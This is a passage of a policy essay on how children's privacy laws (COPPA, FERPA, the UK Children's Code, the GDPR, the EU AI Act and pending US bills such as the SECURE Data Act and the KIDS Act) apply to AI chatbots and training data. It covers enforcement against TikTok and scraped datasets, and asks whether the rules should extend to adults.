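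A large payment is certain, avoids a trial, and draws other companies' attention, but it may not deter a company of TikTok's size much. Shepardson puts TikTok's US audience at more than 200 million people, so even the full $400 million is less than $2 a user. COPPA penalties go to the US Treasury rather than to the children. Those who used Musical.ly or TikTok when they were under 13 shared $1.1 million from a private settlement in 2022, according to IAPP's *Federal court approves $1.1M TikTok settlement over COPPA allegations* (2022). Another proposed class action is going ahead under state laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Consumers Win Final Order Advancing Kids' Privacy Claims* (2025).

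A monetary penalty also lets a company keep what it has learned from the data. Kurbo had to destroy its models, but the government announced no such requirement for TikTok, even though TikTok's recommendation software learns from what users watch.

The conduct order did not work well either, if the 2024 allegations are true. Ten years of reports are of little use unless someone reads them and acts. But that would justify stronger supervision, such as independent tests of TikTok's age checks, rather than ending the existing supervision in exchange for payment. The conditional payment also gave the government a financial reason to argue that its own order was unnecessary. For now, the judge's refusal has produced a better result than the parties proposed, since the government is due $300 million and the order remains in force.

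### The wait for a first UK fine

Companies had to follow the Children's Code from September 2, 2021. In February 2026, about four years and five months later, the ICO issued its first fine for conduct since that date, against MediaLab. It fined Reddit later that month. TikTok's £12.7 million fine in April 2023 was for conduct between May 2018 and July 2020, before companies had to follow the Code.

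Most of that time passed before the investigations began. The ICO announced its inquiries into Reddit and Imgur in March 2025 and fined both companies within a year. For the first few years, the ICO relied mainly on guidance, audits and private pressure. This approach may have worked with the largest companies, which announced many of the changes that Wood counted, but Imgur had no age checks for four years after the Code took effect.

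The ICO has so far used fines less often than the FTC, and the three in the table total about £27.4 million. These fines penalise past conduct. The ICO did not attach to them any requirement comparable to ten years of reports, and no court supervises the changes a company makes after a British fine. The ICO can separately order a company to change its practices, as it threatened to do with Snap.

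### How many companies comply

Enforcement records cover only the cases regulators choose to investigate. The 2018 audit of children's apps by Reyes and colleagues gives a better idea of how common violations were. It found potential violations in more than half of the apps. The researchers ran each app on Android phones modified to record what data the app read and where it sent that data. Software tapped the screen at random in place of a child. Random taps cannot provide verifiable parental consent, so any app that sent personal information during the test did so without it.

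The clearest violations were by 281 apps (4.8%) that collected a child's location or contact details. Most of the others sent device identifiers, which COPPA sometimes allows without consent. The researchers could see the identifiers leave the phone but not what the recipients did with them, so they called the violations potential. Sending a permanent identifier along with Google's advertising number is harder to excuse, because it defeats the purpose of that number, which users can reset to avoid being followed. Of the 3,454 apps that sent the advertising number, 66% also sent a permanent identifier.

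Newer audits suggest that the problem outlasted the large YouTube penalty of 2019:

- In *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!* (2023), Ruoxi Sun and colleagues examined 20,195 Android apps that were made for children or included them in their audience. Of those in Google's program for families, 81% contained tracking code and 4.5% asked for permission to use the phone's location.
- In *Targeted and Troublesome* (2024), Zahra Moti and colleagues visited about 2,000 children's websites from five locations. Around 90% contained at least one tracker, and about 27% showed targeted advertisements.
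- In *DiffAudit* (2024), Olivia Figueira and colleagues recorded more than 440,000 messages sent by popular services such as Roblox, TikTok and Duolingo. They compared accounts for children, teenagers and adults, and found that the services often treated them alike and sent some data before learning the user's age.

These figures show that tracking remained common on services for children, roughly what one would expect when the FTC brings fewer than two cases a year. They do not show whether compliance has improved since 2018, because each team measured something different. Tracking code inside an app may also go unused. The method used in *DiffAudit* would work well for chatbots. A regulator could open accounts for a 12-year-old, a 15-year-old and an adult, hold the same conversation in each, and compare where the data goes. As with Ed, this test would not show what happens on the company's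 own servers.

### What the limits cost children

Enforcement can also reduce what companies make for children. After its settlement, YouTube stopped personalising advertisements in January 2020 on every video labelled as made for kids. *COPPAcalypse?* (2023), by the economist Garrett Johnson and colleagues, compared children's channels with others before and after the change, using a sample of 5,066 leading American channels. The children's channels produced 13% less content, and some moved towards videos for a general audience. Views of their videos fell by 22%. Both production and viewing became more concentrated in the largest channels.

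The loss of targeted advertising explains only part of those losses. YouTube also turned off comments and some other features on children's videos, and made the videos harder to recommend to the right viewers. The pandemic began within three months and changed what children watched, although the comparison with other channels should remove some of that effect. Having fewer videos may not be bad for children, who already had plenty. Parents might be pleased if the lost videos were mostly cheap toy advertisements, but children would be worse off if they lost science lessons by small producers.

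*Ban Targeted Advertising?* (2024), by Tobias Kircher and Jens Foerderer, found a similar pattern in games after Google decided in 2019 to bar targeted advertising from children's games on Android. Developers of the affected games released fewer updates with new features than developers of other games. The decline was steepest among young firms, firms with few other products, and firms that depended on advertising. The ban was an app store rule rather than a penalty, but a law with the same content would probably have similar effects.

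Neither study measured what children gained in privacy, so the studies don't show whether the limits were worth it. They suggest that strict limits on data favour large companies, which can spread the cost or earn money in other ways. A tutoring company that charges school districts for each pupil would lose little if it could not use pupils' data for advertising. A company that relies on advertising to fund a free chatbot might require a subscription for children or bar them, as Facebook did.

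### How little of the record concerns generative AI

Almost all of these cases are about videos, games, toys, websites and ordinary apps. The FTC does not appear to have obtained a COPPA order against a company over how its chatbot handled children's data. The recent cases on the FTC's list of children's privacy actions in May 2026 included two anonymous messaging apps, a robot toy and a video game, but no generative AI. There is no public FERPA decision on an AI vendor. In Europe, the main cases are the ICO's closed case against Snap, its investigations of Grok, and Italy's fines against Replika's maker and OpenAI. A court annulled the OpenAI fine.

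In January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint about the risks of My AI for young users to the Justice Department. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, opposed the referral, and the Justice Department does not appear to have sued.

Under Ferguson, the FTC began by gathering information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the FTC asked how the companies make money from users' attention, test for harm to children, enforce their age limits, and use or share what people reveal in conversation.

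The answers could show whether companies train their models on children's chats. But the FTC issued these orders under its power to study industries, and they are not accusations of lawbreaking. Such studies can take years. The FTC ordered social media and video companies to hand over similar information in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. It does not appear to have published findings on chatbots yet.

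In January 2026 the FTC's head of consumer protection, Chris Mufarrige, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's plans for new rules, as Coyer (2026) reported in *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*. But he also said that children's privacy would remain a large part of its enforcement work. A month earlier the FTC had cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake product reviews, citing President Trump's plan to remove obstacles to AI. The Rytr case did not involve children, but together with the TikTok motion it shows that the government or a judge can end a long-term order early.

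In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, which covers users of any age, so a case could reach the girl's home chatbot even though COPPA does not. But a first offence would probably bring no penalty, as in Illuminate's case, and the FTC Act does not require parental consent before a company trains on a child's chats.

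## Applying these rules to AI users of all ages

The girl's mother uses the home chatbot too. She asks it about a lump under her arm, a row with her manager and her daughter's trouble with reading. COPPA does not protect what she types, because she is an adult, and FERPA does not, because no school holds it. A state privacy law may give her some rights, but her federal protection comes mostly from the FTC's general power to stop unfair or deceptive conduct. Extending the children's rules to adults could give her more protection, though some of those rules rely on facts about childhood that don't apply to her.

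### What changes when the user is an adult

COPPA lets a parent decide what happens to a child's data, and FERPA often lets a school decide, but nobody decides for the mother. An employer that buys a chatbot for its staff is her closest equivalent to a school district, since it can also negotiate terms for thousands of people at once. However, her employer may want to read the chats itself, and it could fire her over them.

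Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed making technology companies "information fiduciaries" that owe users a duty of loyalty, much as doctors owe one to their patients. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company that profits from its users' data cannot easily be loyal to both its users and its shareholders.

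Overruling an adult is also harder to justify. Few people mind if the law ignores a seven-year-old's wish to hand over her data, but an adult with a rare disease may have good reasons to let a company train a medical model on her chats. She would keep that choice if COPPA's separate consent requirement applied to adults, but not under a ban like the one California has enacted for pupils' data.

Free speech objections also carry more weight when a rule covers everyone. In *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that a right to control information about yourself is a right to stop others from speaking about you. The Supreme Court moved partway towards that view in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), when it struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. Courts have already blocked parts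 of California's design code on First Amendment grounds, even though it protects only children. But Volokh accepts that the law can enforce a promise of confidentiality, so his argument is much weaker against limits on training AI with private chats than against limits on training it with public posts.

Companies would also lose more, because children's chats are a small part of a developer's data, while everybody's chats are a main source of evidence about how people use its product. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) quotes Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, making the objection at a June 2026 hearing on a national privacy bill: "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate."

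Some evidence supports this worry. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million Android apps and estimated that the EU's privacy law drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. The study did not measure the privacy people gained, and some of the lost apps may have been viable only because they sold data.

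### How well adults understand what they agree to

The case for treating adults differently assumes that they can look after themselves. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, disputes this in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). Most people do not read privacy notices or understand them, and those who do still face too many companies to manage. Harm also tends to come from combining pieces of data that seemed harmless when people gave them up, and nobody can foresee those combinations when they consent. The dilemma is that having the law decide for people would deny them choices they are entitled to make, so Solove doesn't recommend that either.

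Studies of adults support his description:

- The parents who consented after failing Ma and colleagues' quiz were adults.
- In *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023), Joseph Turow and colleagues asked 2,014 US adults 17 true-or-false questions about what companies and the law do with personal data. Some 77% got nine or fewer right, which is about what guessing would produce.
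- Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 university students to join an invented social network for *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018). Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this.

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues read the privacy policies of six leading US AI developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Four appeared to include children's chats in training.

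None of these studies gave the same test to adults and children, so they cannot show that the two groups understand equally little. Adults also have other advantages, such as being able to complain, sue, cancel a subscription and learn from a mistake. And someone can make a reasonable choice about a product without knowing how it works. But the evidence does undermine the idea that an adult's click shows agreement to training. That is a good argument for leaving training off until the user turns it on, which would still let the patient with the rare disease contribute.

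In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove proposes a middle course in which the law would treat most privacy consent as a weak and limited permission. A company would still have to avoid unreasonable risks and respect people's reasonable expectations, whatever they had clicked. The Children's Code works in much the same way.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Cornell Tech, starts from the situation in which people share information, and age is only one part of that. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that a flow of data is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Whether it fits depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A tutor's note that the girl "may have a reading difficulty" fits a school's norms if it goes to her teacher but violates them if it goes to an insurer. The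 mother's question about the lump would belong in a doctor's file but not in a training set.

Nissenbaum's test works for both children and adults without requiring proof that adults are incompetent. It is less helpful where norms have not settled, and few people have firm expectations about chatbots yet. If every company trains on chats for long enough, users may come to expect it. To address this, Nissenbaum asks whether a new practice serves the purposes of a setting such as health or education, but regulators and companies will often disagree about that.

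### Data copied from the web

COPPA and FERPA both assume a relationship, either a child using a service or a pupil attending a school. But developers also train models on text and images that automated crawlers copy from public websites. The people in that material may never have used the developer's product, and the developer usually doesn't know who or how old they are.

The data used to train AI image generators has included links to photos of children. LAION-5B, a dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, contains links to 5.85 billion captioned images. Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch checked fewer than 0.0001% of them in 2024 and found 170 photos of Brazilian children and 190 of Australian children. One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool. Han was looking for children, so her results don't show what share of the dataset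 they make up. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had already found more than 3,000 entries in the dataset that he suspected led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and later published a cleaned version.

Researchers have collected children's writing too. For *Effects of Age and Gender on Blogging* (2006), Jonathan Schler and colleagues gathered the posts of more than 19,000 bloggers, 8,240 of them aged 13 to 17, and other researchers have used the collection since. Schler's team used it to train software that correctly placed bloggers in one of three age groups about three-quarters of the time. The teenagers' public posts therefore helped build a tool for inferring facts that other writers had not disclosed.

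Suppose the mother posts a photo of her daughter in the school play, with her name and school in the caption, and a crawler copies it. COPPA applies to information that a company collects online from a child, so it does not cover what a parent posts. If the girl had posted the photo herself on a children's website, that site would have needed parental consent to let her publish it. The crawler's owner would probably not need consent, because the COPPA Rule covers outside companies that knowingly collect data "directly from users" of a children's service, and a crawler copies the page from the site.

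The school might also have published the photo. FERPA lets schools release "directory information", such as names, photographs and sports results, if they have told parents and given them a chance to object. The usual limits on sharing records further do not apply to this information. A parent who wants to keep her daughter out of training sets therefore has to object before the school publishes anything.

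UK law does cover the crawler, because the UK GDPR applies to personal data from any source, including public websites. The developer needs a lawful basis, and the ICO concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interests was likely to be the only one available for training on scraped data. A developer that relies on it must give children's interests extra weight, which is difficult if it cannot tell which of several billion images show children. The developer must also tell people what it is doing, unless that would take disproportionate effort.

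Enforcement against scrapers has been slow. The ICO fined Clearview AI, a US company that built a face recognition database from photos on the web, more than £7.5 million in May 2022. Clearview argued that UK law did not apply to it, and the two were still litigating that question in October 2025, when a higher tribunal ruled for the ICO.

### Facts that a model infers

Inferences create a similar gap. When the mother asks the chatbot why her daughter reads slowly, it may store a note that the girl is possibly dyslexic. The FTC has said that COPPA does not cover inferences from sources other than the child, so it does not protect this note. FERPA would cover the same note if the homework tutor's company kept it for the school, but it does not apply to a chatbot that the mother uses at home.

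Under the UK GDPR, the note is the daughter's personal data even if it is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), decided before Brexit, the EU's top court similarly held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script were the candidate's personal data. The girl could ask to see the note and have it corrected, but only if she knew it existed, and few children would think to ask a company about things their mother had told its chatbot.

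### Three general regimes

The EU's GDPR protects adults and children under one set of rules, and it has not required consent for AI training. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted, at a preliminary stage, that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests, partly because users could object. Adults therefore had to opt out, whereas COPPA requires a parent to opt in before an operator gives a child's data to another company for training. Meta said it would exclude the accounts of under-18s, but children still appear in the data because adults post pictures of them.

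The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates what AI systems do more than how companies obtain data. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. "Age" covers the old as well as the young. A companion chatbot that pressed lonely people to keep paying could break this rule whether they were 12 or 82, although significant harm will often be hard to prove.

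The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. It protects pupils and employees alike because both would find it hard to refuse such monitoring. The European Commission reads the ban as covering inferences from faces, voices and other bodily data but not from text, so an AI tutor could still infer from a student's typed answers that she was frustrated.

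Other educational uses count as high-risk, including systems that evaluate learning and use the results to steer it. An adaptive tutor probably qualifies, so its maker would have to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep logs and allow human oversight. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so companies and schools cannot count on the original date.

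The main US proposal is the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act, which Republicans introduced in the House of Representatives on April 21. People could see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale. A company would need consent to use data for a purpose incompatible with those it had disclosed. That sounds like a limit on AI training, but three other provisions would weaken it:

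- As under UK law, the company could list training as a purpose from the start.
- The bill does not restrict the use of personal data for "internal research to develop, improve, or repair" a product. A developer could argue that this covers training on its users' chats.
- "Personal data" excludes publicly available information, including what a business reasonably believes the person, or someone she told, has made public. The mother's unrestricted photo of the school play would have no protection.

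The bill leaves children under 13 to COPPA and requires a parent's consent to process the data of anyone aged 13 to 15. It does not cover people acting as employees, so the mother would have no rights over what she types into a chatbot at work.

All three regimes share devices with the children's rules, but they did not all get them from there:

| Regime | Shared device | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
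| GDPR | Parental consent for online services | Borrowed: the Commission cited COPPA when it proposed an age limit of 13 in 2012 |
| GDPR | Purpose limitation and access to one's own records | Arose separately from the children's laws, out of data protection principles of the 1970s |
| EU AI Act | Ban on exploiting age | Arose separately; EU consumer law has protected people vulnerable because of age since 2005 |
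| EU AI Act | Risk assessment before use | Arose separately, mainly from product safety law |
| SECURE Data Act | A parent's "verifiable consent" for teenagers | Borrowed: the definition closely follows COPPA's |
| SECURE Data Act | Data minimisation and purpose limitation | Borrowed from the GDPR, according to Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act*, a law firm's summary |

The main rule lawmakers have copied from COPPA is parental consent, the only one with no equivalent for adults. They adopted purpose limits and risk assessments independently of COPPA, which suggests that those rules do not depend on the protected person being a child.

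### The case against sector laws

Some critics would rather have one general law than extend any of the children's statutes. A sector law protects information according to who holds it. Federal health privacy law applies when the mother tells her clinic about the lump, but usually not when she tells a chatbot. Her daughter's essay gets different protection in the school's AI tutor than in the chatbot at home. People now use one AI product for health, schoolwork, employment and friendship, so laws divided by sector fit it badly.

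Sector laws can also impose conflicting duties. If Congress passed both the SECURE Data Act and the children's privacy title of the KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills, a chatbot company would face different rules for the same 15-year-old. The SECURE Data Act would require a parent's consent and let only a parent request deletion, while the KIDS Act would let the teenager consent and request deletion herself.

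Sector laws have advantages. They can be specific where a general law is vague, and Congress has passed them, while it has never passed a general privacy law for businesses. A narrow law can also be useful later for new problems. Congress wrote the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 after a newspaper published a Supreme Court nominee's video rental history, and people now use it to sue websites that share their viewing history. The SECURE Data Act would repeal the 1988 law.

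The bill would also leave the gap around schools open. It exempts data regulated under FERPA, which does not directly bind technology companies. States have filled much of that gap with laws like California's, but the bill would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions. Pupils could end up with less protection than they have now, unless a court decides that state laws about exempt data are unaffected.

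### Federal preemption

Federal preemption, the power of Congress to override state law, may matter more to AI users than any single right in these bills. COPPA bars inconsistent state rules, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Jones v. Google* that states may still let families sue over conduct that COPPA forbids. The SECURE Data Act would preempt much more state law. Finnegan, a law firm, warns that it may preempt Illinois's biometric data law and Washington's health data law. By the same reasoning, it could threaten California's new limits on training AI on pupils' and children's chats.

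Supporters told the June hearing that 22 states have their own privacy laws and that small businesses struggle with the differences. *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, makes a similar case for one national standard. Hawaii's consumer protection office opposes the bill because a federal ceiling would stop the state from responding to new technologies, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026). One standard would be cheaper to follow, but state legislatures have produced nearly all the US rules that specifically address training on chats, and the bill would replace those rules with a standard that hardly restricts such training.

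The last action recorded for the bill in LegiScan's legislative tracker (*US HB8413*) is its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass.

### COPPA 2.0 and the KIDS Act

Bills about minors have come closer to becoming law. The Senate unanimously passed the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, known as COPPA 2.0, on March 5, 2026. Loeb & Loeb report that it would extend COPPA's protections to everyone under 17. The House included its own version in the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which it passed 267 to 117 on June 29.

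Under the House text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), a parent would consent for a child under 14, and teenagers aged 14 to 17 would consent for themselves. Companies could not use minors' data for targeted advertising, and could keep it only as long as "reasonably necessary" to provide what the minor had asked for, unless another law allowed longer storage. The bill would make storing old chats for training harder to justify than it is under the FTC's current Rule, which lets a company keep a child's data to improve its product if it discloses that purpose.

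The House bill also applies Nissenbaum's idea, without naming her. A company could collect a minor's data only in ways "consistent with the context" of the service or relationship, unless the law separately authorised it. But like COPPA's existing ban on demanding unnecessary data, this clause limits collection, not later use. It would not by itself stop the tutor company from training a model on the girl's essay.

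The bill would help the girl more at home because it would apply if a company "should have known" that a user was a minor. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that courts would probably ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. A company whose chatbot had saved the words "I'm in seventh grade" could no longer safely rely on a birth year that made her 14. The Senate's similar test covers knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026).

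This test would affect adults too. The bill says it does not require age checks, but Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation predicts that companies will collect more information about everyone's age to avoid liability (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). In *The House Passed The KIDS Act* (2026), his colleague McKinney urged the Senate to reject the package. The test poses the greatest risk to companies that already store detailed notes on their users, and they could reduce that risk by storing less.

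COPPA 2.0 would do little about scraping. A minor's right to deletion would not cover anything other people had posted, including copies of the minor's own posts. Data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct dealings with, would have to register with the FTC if they knowingly sell minors' data. A developer that copies public web pages to train its own models would not have to register.

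Unlike the SECURE Data Act, the KIDS Act would override only state laws that conflict with it, and it expressly preserves those that give minors greater protection. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the compromise, called it "a floor, not the ceiling". California's limits on training would probably remain in force.

On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a version of the Kids Online Safety Act that differs from the one in the House package, according to Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee advanced four bills that day, some dealing with chatbots, and that several senators have called the House package "toothless". They mainly object that the House removed a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable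 care to prevent certain harms to minors. Neither the KIDS Act nor COPPA 2.0 appears to have become law by early December.

Even if the KIDS Act passes, Congress could still override state AI rules through a separate law. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June to do this. *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that House leaders expected White House support for the children's package, possibly in exchange for later support for a law overriding state AI rules. If Congress made that trade without exempting privacy, minors would keep their minimum federal protections, but adults could lose state protections without gaining federal ones.
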